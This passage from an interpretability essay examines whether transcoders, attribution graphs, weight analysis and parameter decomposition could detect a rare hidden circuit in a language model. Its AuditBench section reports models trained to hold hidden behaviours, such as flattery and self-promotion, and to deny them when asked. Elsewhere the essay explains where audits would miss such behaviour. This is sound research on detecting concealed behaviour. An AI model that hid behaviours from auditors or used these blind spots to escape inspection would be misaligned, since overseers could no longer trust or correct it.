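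A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer entries. Its first-layer entries worked as a look-up table, in which four entries responded to the four inputs for which the answer is yes and produced both the intermediate results and the final answer. Separate transcoders for the two layers recovered the actual steps of the computation.

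The penalty again explains the result, because when the answer is yes, the two-step method needs three active entries (one for each difference and one for the conclusion), while the look-up table needs only one. Writing to a second layer adds little to the penalty, which depends on the length of the vector formed by joining all of an entry's outputs. Two outputs of length 1 have a joint length of √2, about 1.41, if they belong to the same entry, compared with a total of 2 if they belong to separate entries.

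A look-up table is unusually easy to learn when there are only 16 inputs. For language models, the evidence is indirect because nobody knows the true circuits. In GPT-2 Small, a cross-layer transcoder often used more than three times as many entries in the first layer as in later ones, whereas separate transcoders used about the same number in each layer. The two methods also gave different accounts of how Gemma 2 2B recites a software licence, and either could be right. The recitation seemed to rely partly on general features for lists of verbs with separate transcoders, but looked like pure memorisation with the cross-layer transcoder.

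A dictionary entry that linked the three conditions directly to the approval would reveal the payment rule, even if it left out intermediate steps the network took to apply the rule. But it could mislead someone about where to intervene or about what the network would do with inputs unlike the training data.

### Tracing what is active on one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues used their transcoders to draw attribution graphs, which show how entries influence one another on a chosen prompt. They replaced the model's neurons with transcoder entries. Where the transcoder's prediction was wrong, they added an "error node" that supplied the difference. They also held the attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens, at their original values. The resulting model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

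The strength of each connection is the activity of the first entry multiplied by a weight. The full graph can have millions of connections, so an algorithm removes the nodes that have little influence on the output. The smaller graph typically has about a tenth of the nodes and explains 20% less of the behaviour.

Only active entries appear in the graph. Suppose a transcoder does have an entry for the payment rule, and a researcher traces a foreign-language message that mentions a payment but no deadline. The graph could show the features for payment and foreign language, but the rule's entry would be missing.

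Ameisen and colleagues encountered this problem with a circuit that stops Claude 3.5 Haiku from answering questions about unfamiliar people. Familiar names suppress the features for declining to answer, so those features don't appear in graphs for prompts about famous people. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin. The same method would work for the payment rule only if one of the messages triggered it.

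Messages that meet exactly two of the rule's three conditions could help, and a million messages would include about 300 of them. Ameisen and colleagues suggest searching for inactive features that would become active if one other feature were switched off. A similar search could switch on one extra feature at a time in these near-miss messages. With millions of entries to try, this would take a lot of compute, and it would work only if the transcoder already had an entry for the rule.

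Without such an entry, the approval would appear to come partly from an error node, even on a message that triggered the rule. This might not stand out, because error nodes are common. Shi and colleagues reported that about 39% of the influence flowing from input to output in an 18-layer test model passed through them. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request in scrambled capitals for malware, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what led to the refusal.

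Because the graphs treat attention patterns as fixed, they also don't show how the model computes those patterns. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed the model producing the letter next to 1945 but not how it had identified 1945 as correct. For the same reason, a graph could omit a rule that works by directing attention to a particular part of a message.

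Common features can also be missing from the graph because a more specific entry is active in place of a general one, which researchers call absorption. In an example that Shi and colleagues describe, an entry for words beginning with S was inactive on "short", and an entry for that particular word was active instead. If a dictionary had an entry for the payment rule's combination, the separate entries for payments, foreign languages and deadlines might likewise be inactive on exactly the messages that trigger the rule. Filtering messages by those three entries would then miss those messages.

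The weights between transcoder entries exist whether or not the entries are active, so they could in principle reveal an idle rule. Ameisen and colleagues used these weights to work out how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds small numbers, but found most of the weights hard to understand, partly because of interference weights.

### Features of the activations, or of the model

Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025) argues more generally that studying each layer's activations in isolation tends to reveal patterns in the activations that may not be the features the model computes with.

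Activations contain structure that the model does not use. If a model's two inputs always lie on a complicated curve, its activations will reflect that curve even if the model treats the inputs as unrelated. If the model does use a curve, a dictionary may divide it differently than the model does, for example into 500 directions when the model uses 100.

A dictionary may also combine properties that the model keeps separate. Suppose the objects in the data are red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles, and later layers use colour and shape independently. A dictionary with one entry for each kind of object has one active entry per object, rather than the two it would have with separate entries for colours and shapes, so the sparsity penalty favours the combined entries.

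The final example involves computation in superposition. Ten neurons can jointly approximate x², but later layers need only one weighted sum of their outputs, and the other nine independent directions in the neurons' activity are by-products. If 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 functions, with ten neurons per function, each neuron serves about 20 functions. A dictionary would probably find many directions related to each function but not the one that later layers use. Its entries might look meaningful in examples and still interact in ways that nobody could follow.

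The example of colours and shapes matters most for the payment rule, because the sparsity penalty alone could create a dictionary entry for foreign payments with deadlines. Such an entry would therefore not prove that the model has a rule for them, nor would separate entries for the three features prove that it lacks one.

One reader of the post objected that researchers can test a direction by changing the activations along it and checking whether the output changes as expected. The Apollo researchers replied that this shows the direction has an effect, but can't distinguish the model's own feature from a direction close to it. Another reader argued that entries for red squares and red circles still contain the right concepts, and that adding their effects together gives the effect of "red". The reply was that the same defence applies to raw neurons, which describe the activations perfectly,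 and that the whole task is to find the model's own divisions.

The Apollo researchers conceded that dictionaries don't always learn entries for combinations of features rather than for individual features. For example, if three features from each of two families are active at once, a dictionary with an entry for each feature needs only six active entries, while one with an entry for each cross-family pair needs nine. The researchers also agreed that transcoders are an improvement, because transcoders use information from more than one point in the network, but they expected current versions to have similar problems. If a layer only rotates its input, any unused curve in the input reappears in the output, and a transcoder will still learn entries for pieces of that curve.

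The Apollo researchers acknowledged that the post's thought experiments aren't a conclusive argument, but some measurements support their concern. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that simple random baselines matched fully trained dictionaries. In some of these baselines, part of the dictionary keeps its random starting values while the rest trains normally. One common test measures how well a language model can predict an entry's activity from a description of the entry. Shi and colleagues report that such baselines scored 0.87 on this test and ordinary dictionaries 0.90. High scores therefore don't show that an entry's direction plays any role in the model's computation.

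But other tests do show a difference between trained dictionaries and ones with random directions. Shi and colleagues cite a study that used dictionary entries to change which of two people GPT-2 Small named at the end of a sentence. The dictionaries with random directions did markedly worse.

### Traces and targeted data

A circuit has to change the activations to have any effect, so it leaves traces when it runs. If a researcher has a message that triggered the payment rule, a dictionary can help explain what happened. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a sentence in which John says he wants to be alone, and asked whether John feels sad or happy. They then switched off each active dictionary entry in turn. The two entries that affected the answer most represented sadness and a wish to be alone, which are plausible intermediate steps.

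Cross-layer transcoders can also recover much of a circuit that researchers already know. In *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire applied them to the part of GPT-2 that compares numbers. It concluded that the method can find interesting structure with little guidance, but noticed some differences from the mechanism described in earlier work.

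Researchers can also train the dictionary on data in which a rare circuit acts more often. The payment rule acts on one message in a million overall, but on one in 10,000 messages about payments. In a dictionary trained only on those messages, the rule would act about once in a million tokens instead of once in 100 million. By the rule of thumb from Claude 3 Sonnet, a dictionary with about a million live entries would then have an even chance of including one for the payment rule. The smallest of the three Sonnet dictionaries had that many. Training only on foreign-language messages about payments would reduce the number of live entries needed to about 10,000.

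This works only if the researcher guesses at least one of the rule's conditions, but payments are an obvious place to look for costly mistakes. Narrowing the data could also create false rules, because features that are distinct across all messages might always coincide in a small, specialised sample. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that reconstruction alone can't reliably separate two features that always occur together in the data.

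Some evidence suggests that targeted training helps. The GPT-2 Small study also compared dictionaries trained on sentences from the task with dictionaries trained on general text. The researchers tested whether the entries preserved the model's behaviour on the task, whether removing them disrupted it, and whether editing a few of them changed the answer as intended. The task-specific dictionaries performed almost as well as one built from known labels, while the general ones did worse on every test. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the researchers tuned the task-specific dictionaries more thoroughly.

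### Audits of planted behaviours

Audits provide a more realistic test, because the investigator doesn't know what to look for. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it when asked. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

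| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation and varied prompts that make the model write as the user | 53.2% |
| Conversation and varied prompts that make the model continue plain text | 58.0% |

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a sparse autoencoder gave their agent little benefit over ordinary conversation, however they had trained the model. This is only weak evidence that the dictionary contained nothing useful, because the agent sometimes made little use of a tool, failed to separate the tool's useful results from noise, or did not turn good evidence into a correct guess.

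The planted behaviours were also far more common than the payment rule. Some, such as flattery and self-promotion, appeared in many ordinary replies and could be reliably exposed just by talking to the model. Others, such as loyalty to a particular country, might appear only when a relevant subject came up. But none was rare in training. Half of the models learned from 6,000 example conversations, 3,000 of which demonstrated the behaviour. The others learned from 40,000 documents describing it. Sheshadri and colleagues then confirmed that each behaviour was present using 50 scenarios designed to bring it out.

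Finding such behaviours would therefore not have shown that a dictionary could find a rarely used circuit. The way the agent used the dictionary would also have made the payment rule very hard to detect. The tool showed which entries were active on 50 general-purpose prompts. If those prompts resembled the company's messages, the chance that any of them triggered the rule would be about one in 20,000. The tool also discarded tokens whose active entries had no common theme, treating them as probable noise. A payment, a foreign language and a deadline have no obvious common theme, so the tool might have discarded the rule's only appearance.

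## Methods that read circuits from the weights

The dictionary tool in those audits showed only what was active on 50 prompts. A circuit's weights are in the network whether or not the circuit runs, so someone who could read them directly wouldn't need an input that triggers it. This can work in small networks: Adler and colleagues recovered nearly every pair their network had learned well by comparing its first-layer weights, without activations. Each input feature in that network had its own set of weights, but a language model's features are in superposition, so a researcher first has to work out how strongly one feature connects to another.

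### Virtual weights between features

Suppose one feature writes along a direction d in the activation space, and a later feature reads along a direction e. The strength of their connection is e · d. Researchers call this strength a virtual weight, because the network doesn't store it as a separate number. With 100 features on each side there are 10,000 virtual weights, and all of these connections pass through the same dimensions.

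Olah and colleagues studied virtual weights with the 2022 compression model, using 100 features and 20 dimensions. Ideally, each feature would connect to its own output with a weight of 1 and to the other 99 outputs with a weight of 0. The network can't achieve this, because connections that pass through 20 dimensions form a table of weights with at most 20 independent rows, and the ideal table has 100. If the network treats all the features alike, the bound on leaks described earlier implies that the unwanted weights, called interference weights, have a typical size of at least 0.2.

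Interference can be defined by comparing each virtual weight with the value it would have in a network with enough room for every feature, or by removing the weight and checking whether the loss rises. When an idle circuit would also exist in the larger network, its weights are real under the first definition but count as interference under the second, unless the data includes an input on which they help.

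When Olah and colleagues trained a second network from a different random start, the useful weights were large again, but the interference weights were unrelated to those in the first network. In a harder version, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and outputs that depended on several inputs, useful weights and interference weights overlapped in size. The team therefore compared other quick indicators, including a weight's average effect and how often it has any effect. Judging weights by how often they have an effect puts a rarely used circuit at a disadvantage, even if the circuit is useful.

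The team thinks AI alignment research can probably ignore interference weights, but says this assumption needs serious scrutiny. The weights affect what the network computes, and one hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly in ways that cause a network to make mistakes.

### Interference in a tiny language model

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference weights in a one-layer language model with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its neurons with a transcoder and calculated the virtual weights between tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs. There were 331 million virtual weights, over 100 times the number of parameters in the model.

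In one example, the model has to predict "E" after "IN" in the word ACETYLCHOLINE. The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" instead favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This weight can only make predictions worse, but other connections usually make "utions" so improbable that the weight has little effect.

Turner and colleagues scored each weight in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how much the model's output probabilities change if the weight is removed. For a weight w that leads directly to one possible next token, it is

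½w² × the average of s²p(1 − p)

where s is the activity of the weight's source and p is the probability the model gives that token. For example, a weight of 3 from a source with activity 1 scores 0.95 if p is 0.3, but only 0.000045 if p is 0.00001. The "utions" weight scored about a thousandth as much as the most effective weights from "IN".

Helpfulness measures how much the loss rises, on average, when the weight is removed. It is negative for a harmful weight.

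Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. The largest weights from a feature for Chinese text favoured Chinese characters, but those from a feature for French word endings favoured Arabic script. Effectiveness was a better guide than size to whether a weight was helpful, since nearly all of the most effective weights were. Moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful.

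Removing the least effective 70% of weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). But nearly half of the weights in a random sample were at least slightly helpful on average, which suggests that tens of millions would still need to be read in a one-layer model. Turner and colleagues concluded that progress depends more on finding a better set of features than on improving the scores.

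### Rare use and average scores

Both scores are averages over ordinary text, so a weight's score is its effect when used multiplied by how often it is used. A weight that changes the output by 1 nat on one token in 100 million has the same effectiveness, 10⁻⁸, as a weight that changes it by a millionth of a nat on one token in 100. The first could belong to the payment rule, while the second could be harmless interference.

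The cut-offs that Turner and colleagues used make it possible to estimate how rare a weight's use can be before filtering removes it.

| Weights removed | Rise in loss (nats) | Rarest use kept, at 1 nat per use | Rarest use kept, at 0.01 nats per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 | Once in 110 billion tokens | Once in 1.1 billion tokens |
| 70% | 0.01 | Once in 7.8 billion tokens | Once in 78 million tokens |
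| 85% | 0.07 | Once in 1.2 billion tokens | Once in 12 million tokens |

The payment rule acts about once in 100 million tokens. If removing one of its weights changed the output by 1 nat each time the rule acted, all three cut-offs would keep that weight. If ten weights shared the computation equally, each would score a hundredth as much, because effectiveness depends on the square of the weight. The 70% cut-off would remove them all. Sharing a computation among many weights therefore makes a rare circuit much harder to distinguish from noise.

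A weight that passes the cut-off could still go unnoticed, since even the strictest cut-off in the table keeps about 50 million others. The scores also measure how much predictions change but not the consequences, so a token that approves a large payment counts no more than a comma if their probabilities change by the same amount.

The amount of text also limits these estimates. Turner and colleagues estimated effectiveness from about 537 million tokens. A circuit that runs once in 10 billion tokens has a 95% chance of never running in a sample of that size, and its weights would then usually score zero. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many virtual weights connected features that were never active together across millions of tokens. Anthropic's researchers suggested that these were interference weights, though Turner and colleagues note that there was no further evidence for this. The weights of a rarely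 used circuit could also connect features that were never active together in that many tokens.

Neither study tests its measures on rare circuits. A simple improvement would be to record each weight's largest effect as well as its average. This would distinguish the two weights with a score of 10⁻⁸, whose effects when used differ by a factor of a million, but it wouldn't help with a circuit that never ran in the sample.

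### Splitting the weights into simple pieces

Parameter decomposition works directly with the network's weights and doesn't need a feature dictionary. Bushnaq and colleagues, whose count of circuit pieces appeared earlier, begin by writing each weight matrix W as a sum:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each piece reads along one direction, v, and writes along another, u. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so circuits in superposition can have separate pieces. The remainder, Δ, is whatever the pieces leave out, and a penalty keeps it small.

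A second neural network then estimates how important each piece is on each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training penalises the total importance so that as few pieces as possible count as necessary for any one token.

The ablation test checks these estimates. It multiplies each piece by

g + (1 − g)r

where g is the piece's importance and r can be any number from 0 to 1. A piece with an importance of 1 always stays. A piece with an importance of 0 may stay, disappear or be weakened, and the model's output should barely change in any of these cases. Training tries random values of r, as well as values that an optimiser chooses to do as much damage as possible.

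The output must stay the same no matter which of the unimportant pieces are removed, not just when all of them are removed at once. Suppose one piece adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output by 5, so both must count as important.

This requirement also makes it hard for a decomposition to succeed as a look-up table, with one piece for each training input that reproduces the right output for that input alone. Such a decomposition would fail the test when the pieces for other inputs were left partly switched on. Parameter decomposition should therefore be less prone than transcoders to memorising its training data.

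The method assumes that a network's weights are the sum of its circuits' weights, which Olah and colleagues suspect is often untrue. Suppose a single number stores two features in opposite directions, as in the first table of the first section, and the network has to double both. Each doubling circuit on its own needs a weight of 2, so adding the two circuits gives 4, but a single weight of 2 doubles both features. One could treat this shared weight as a single piece, but in more complicated cases, circuits may share their weights only partly.

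### From toy networks to a language model

The first version of the method, in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, already required the parts to add up to the original weights and be as simple as possible, with only a few needed for any input. According to Apollo Research's *All Science Papers*, it recovered features from superposition and found representations spread across layers in toy networks. The developers explained in the comments on the LessWrong post *attribution based parameter decomposition* that parts count as inactive only if the output stays the same throughout every possible way of gradually switching them off.

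Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) report in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* that that version was impractical for larger networks because it took too much computation and was sensitive to its settings. Each part also contained as many numbers as the whole network. The stochastic version used pieces that each read one direction and write one direction, and tested them with random ablations. For a matrix of 3,072 by 768 weights, such a piece takes 3,840 numbers instead of 2.4 million.

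When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition using only random ablations, an optimiser could still find combinations of ablations that made the model's predictions worse than random guesses. Their 2026 version therefore includes an adversary, an optimiser that searches for these damaging combinations during training.

A short, plausible circuit can leave out most of the computation that matters. For example, in the sentence "The princess lost her crown", the original model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Six pieces seemed to explain this. Some carry the information that "princess" is female, and others respond to "lost" by making a pronoun more likely. With only these six marked as necessary and everything else switched off, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895. But when the adversary chose which other pieces to leave on, the probability fell below 0.0005. An account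 that held up better against the adversary needed 150 pieces.

The pieces can also be used to edit the model. In a case they deliberately chose to be easy, Bushnaq and colleagues changed the direction that one piece writes to, which made the model complete emoticons with the letter "o", as in a surprised face. Fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects.

The decomposition's robustness is limited. The adversary changed the output by 0.83 nats on average with 20 steps of optimisation, and by about 40 nats with 320 steps.

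Scaling up is another difficulty. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, decomposed single matrices from models with up to 8 billion parameters. They tied each piece to a feature of the activations and trained the pieces to reproduce the matrix's output directly. To test whether the pieces were meaningful, they gave a language model four examples of text that activated one piece and one example that activated a different piece, and asked it to pick the odd one out. For pieces from Google's Gemma 2 2B, the language model succeeded 62% of the time with their method and 20%, no better than chance, with Goodfire's. Goodfire's method needs careful tuning for each new model, so it may be able to do better than this comparison suggests.

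The newer method can miss rare circuits because its training no longer requires the pieces to add up to the original weights. If a circuit never runs on the 2 billion tokens used for training, its weights need not appear in any piece.

### A rare circuit among the pieces

Goodfire's method handles rarely used circuits better than an average score does, for two reasons. First, giving a rarely used circuit its own piece has little benefit, but the penalty for that piece's importance is also small, because both depend on how often the circuit runs. Second, the pieces and the remainder must add up to all of the network's weights, including those of idle circuits.

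But this sum doesn't determine how to divide the weights. The payment rule's weights could end up in pieces used mainly by common circuits, or in the remainder, which the method treats as unimportant on every token. The method can learn that these weights belong together only from inputs on which the rule runs. Training used about 13 billion tokens, in 400,000 steps of 32,768 tokens each. A rule that acts once in 100 million tokens would have acted about 130 times, or about once every 3,000 steps. The network that estimates importance would have to learn to recognise the rule's conditions from those few cases.

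Even if the rule got its own piece, its average importance would be so low that the piece would count as dead. Bushnaq and colleagues report that a clear gap typically separates the pieces in use from the dead ones.

The adversary is also designed to overlook problems that affect only a single input. The researchers make it reuse its choices across many inputs, because if it could tailor them to each input, it could exploit the small errors of idle circuits, as described earlier. They reason that the harm may be limited if an edited model misbehaves on only a few inputs. This is sensible for most editing, but those few inputs are the ones that matter to someone looking for a rule that acts on one message in a million.

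In *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) instead looked for groups of weight directions that could reconstruct the gradient for each input. The gradient shows how a small change in each weight would affect a measure of the output. This method also depends on examples. If the rule has its own ReLU neuron and that neuron is off on every sampled input, the gradient for the neuron's weights is zero.

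Decomposing the model on a narrower set of data could help, though Bushnaq and colleagues propose this mainly to reduce computation. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, by Vigouroux and Sharkey, describes a version that finds only the parts involved in processing chosen inputs and groups everything else into one large part. This method recovered reproducible circuits from small language models. As with targeted dictionaries, it would make the payment rule easier to find only if the investigator guessed at least one of the rule's conditions.

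### Training with mostly zero weights

Another option is to train a network whose circuits are less entangled. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, published by Gao, Rajaram and colleagues in November 2025, describes language models that OpenAI trained on Python code. After each training step, the researchers kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept fewer weights as training went on, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread a computation over many neurons.

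Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that performed well when they held everything outside it at its average activity. The circuits were about a sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. Deleting them severely damaged performance on the tasks. The circuit for closing strings had only 12 nodes (individual neurons or channels) and nine connections. It detects the opening quotation mark, identifies its type and copies that information to the end of the string.

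The researchers predicted mistakes on unusual inputs by reading another circuit. This circuit estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should therefore distort the estimate, and so should a very long list, which dilutes the average. The full model made both mistakes. Someone looking for the payment rule would want this kind of prediction, since it identifies inputs that cause mistakes before anyone comes across them. But the researchers had found the circuit by using examples of the task.

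It is less clear whether Gao and colleagues could have found such circuits without examples. The main components of the string-closing circuit have 41 connections, nine of which belong to the circuit, and they are optimistic about tracing it from the weights alone. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and the parts omitted from the simplified description add 1,217. They expect this circuit would be difficult to trace without examples. Small circuits can also misrepresent the model's computation. Turner and colleagues report that Drori repeated the experiment and found that some of the resulting circuits did so.

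Models with sparse weights also need more computation than ordinary models of similar ability, by a factor that Gao and colleagues estimate at 100 to 1,000. They don't expect sparse models to match the most capable models. As an alternative, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's representation of the quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model's answer changed as intended. They suggest training sparse models in this way on narrow but important kinds of behaviour, such as deception.

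None of the 20 tasks involves rare behaviour, and sparse training may make rare circuits less likely to survive. Weight decay shrinks every remaining weight a little at each step, but training strengthens the payment rule's weights only on examples where the rule is useful. Those weights could easily become small enough for the next cut to set them to zero. A sparse partner could also match an ordinary model closely on average without reproducing a rule that acts on one message in a million. Failing to find the rule in the sparse partner would therefore be weak evidence that the ordinary model doesn't have it.
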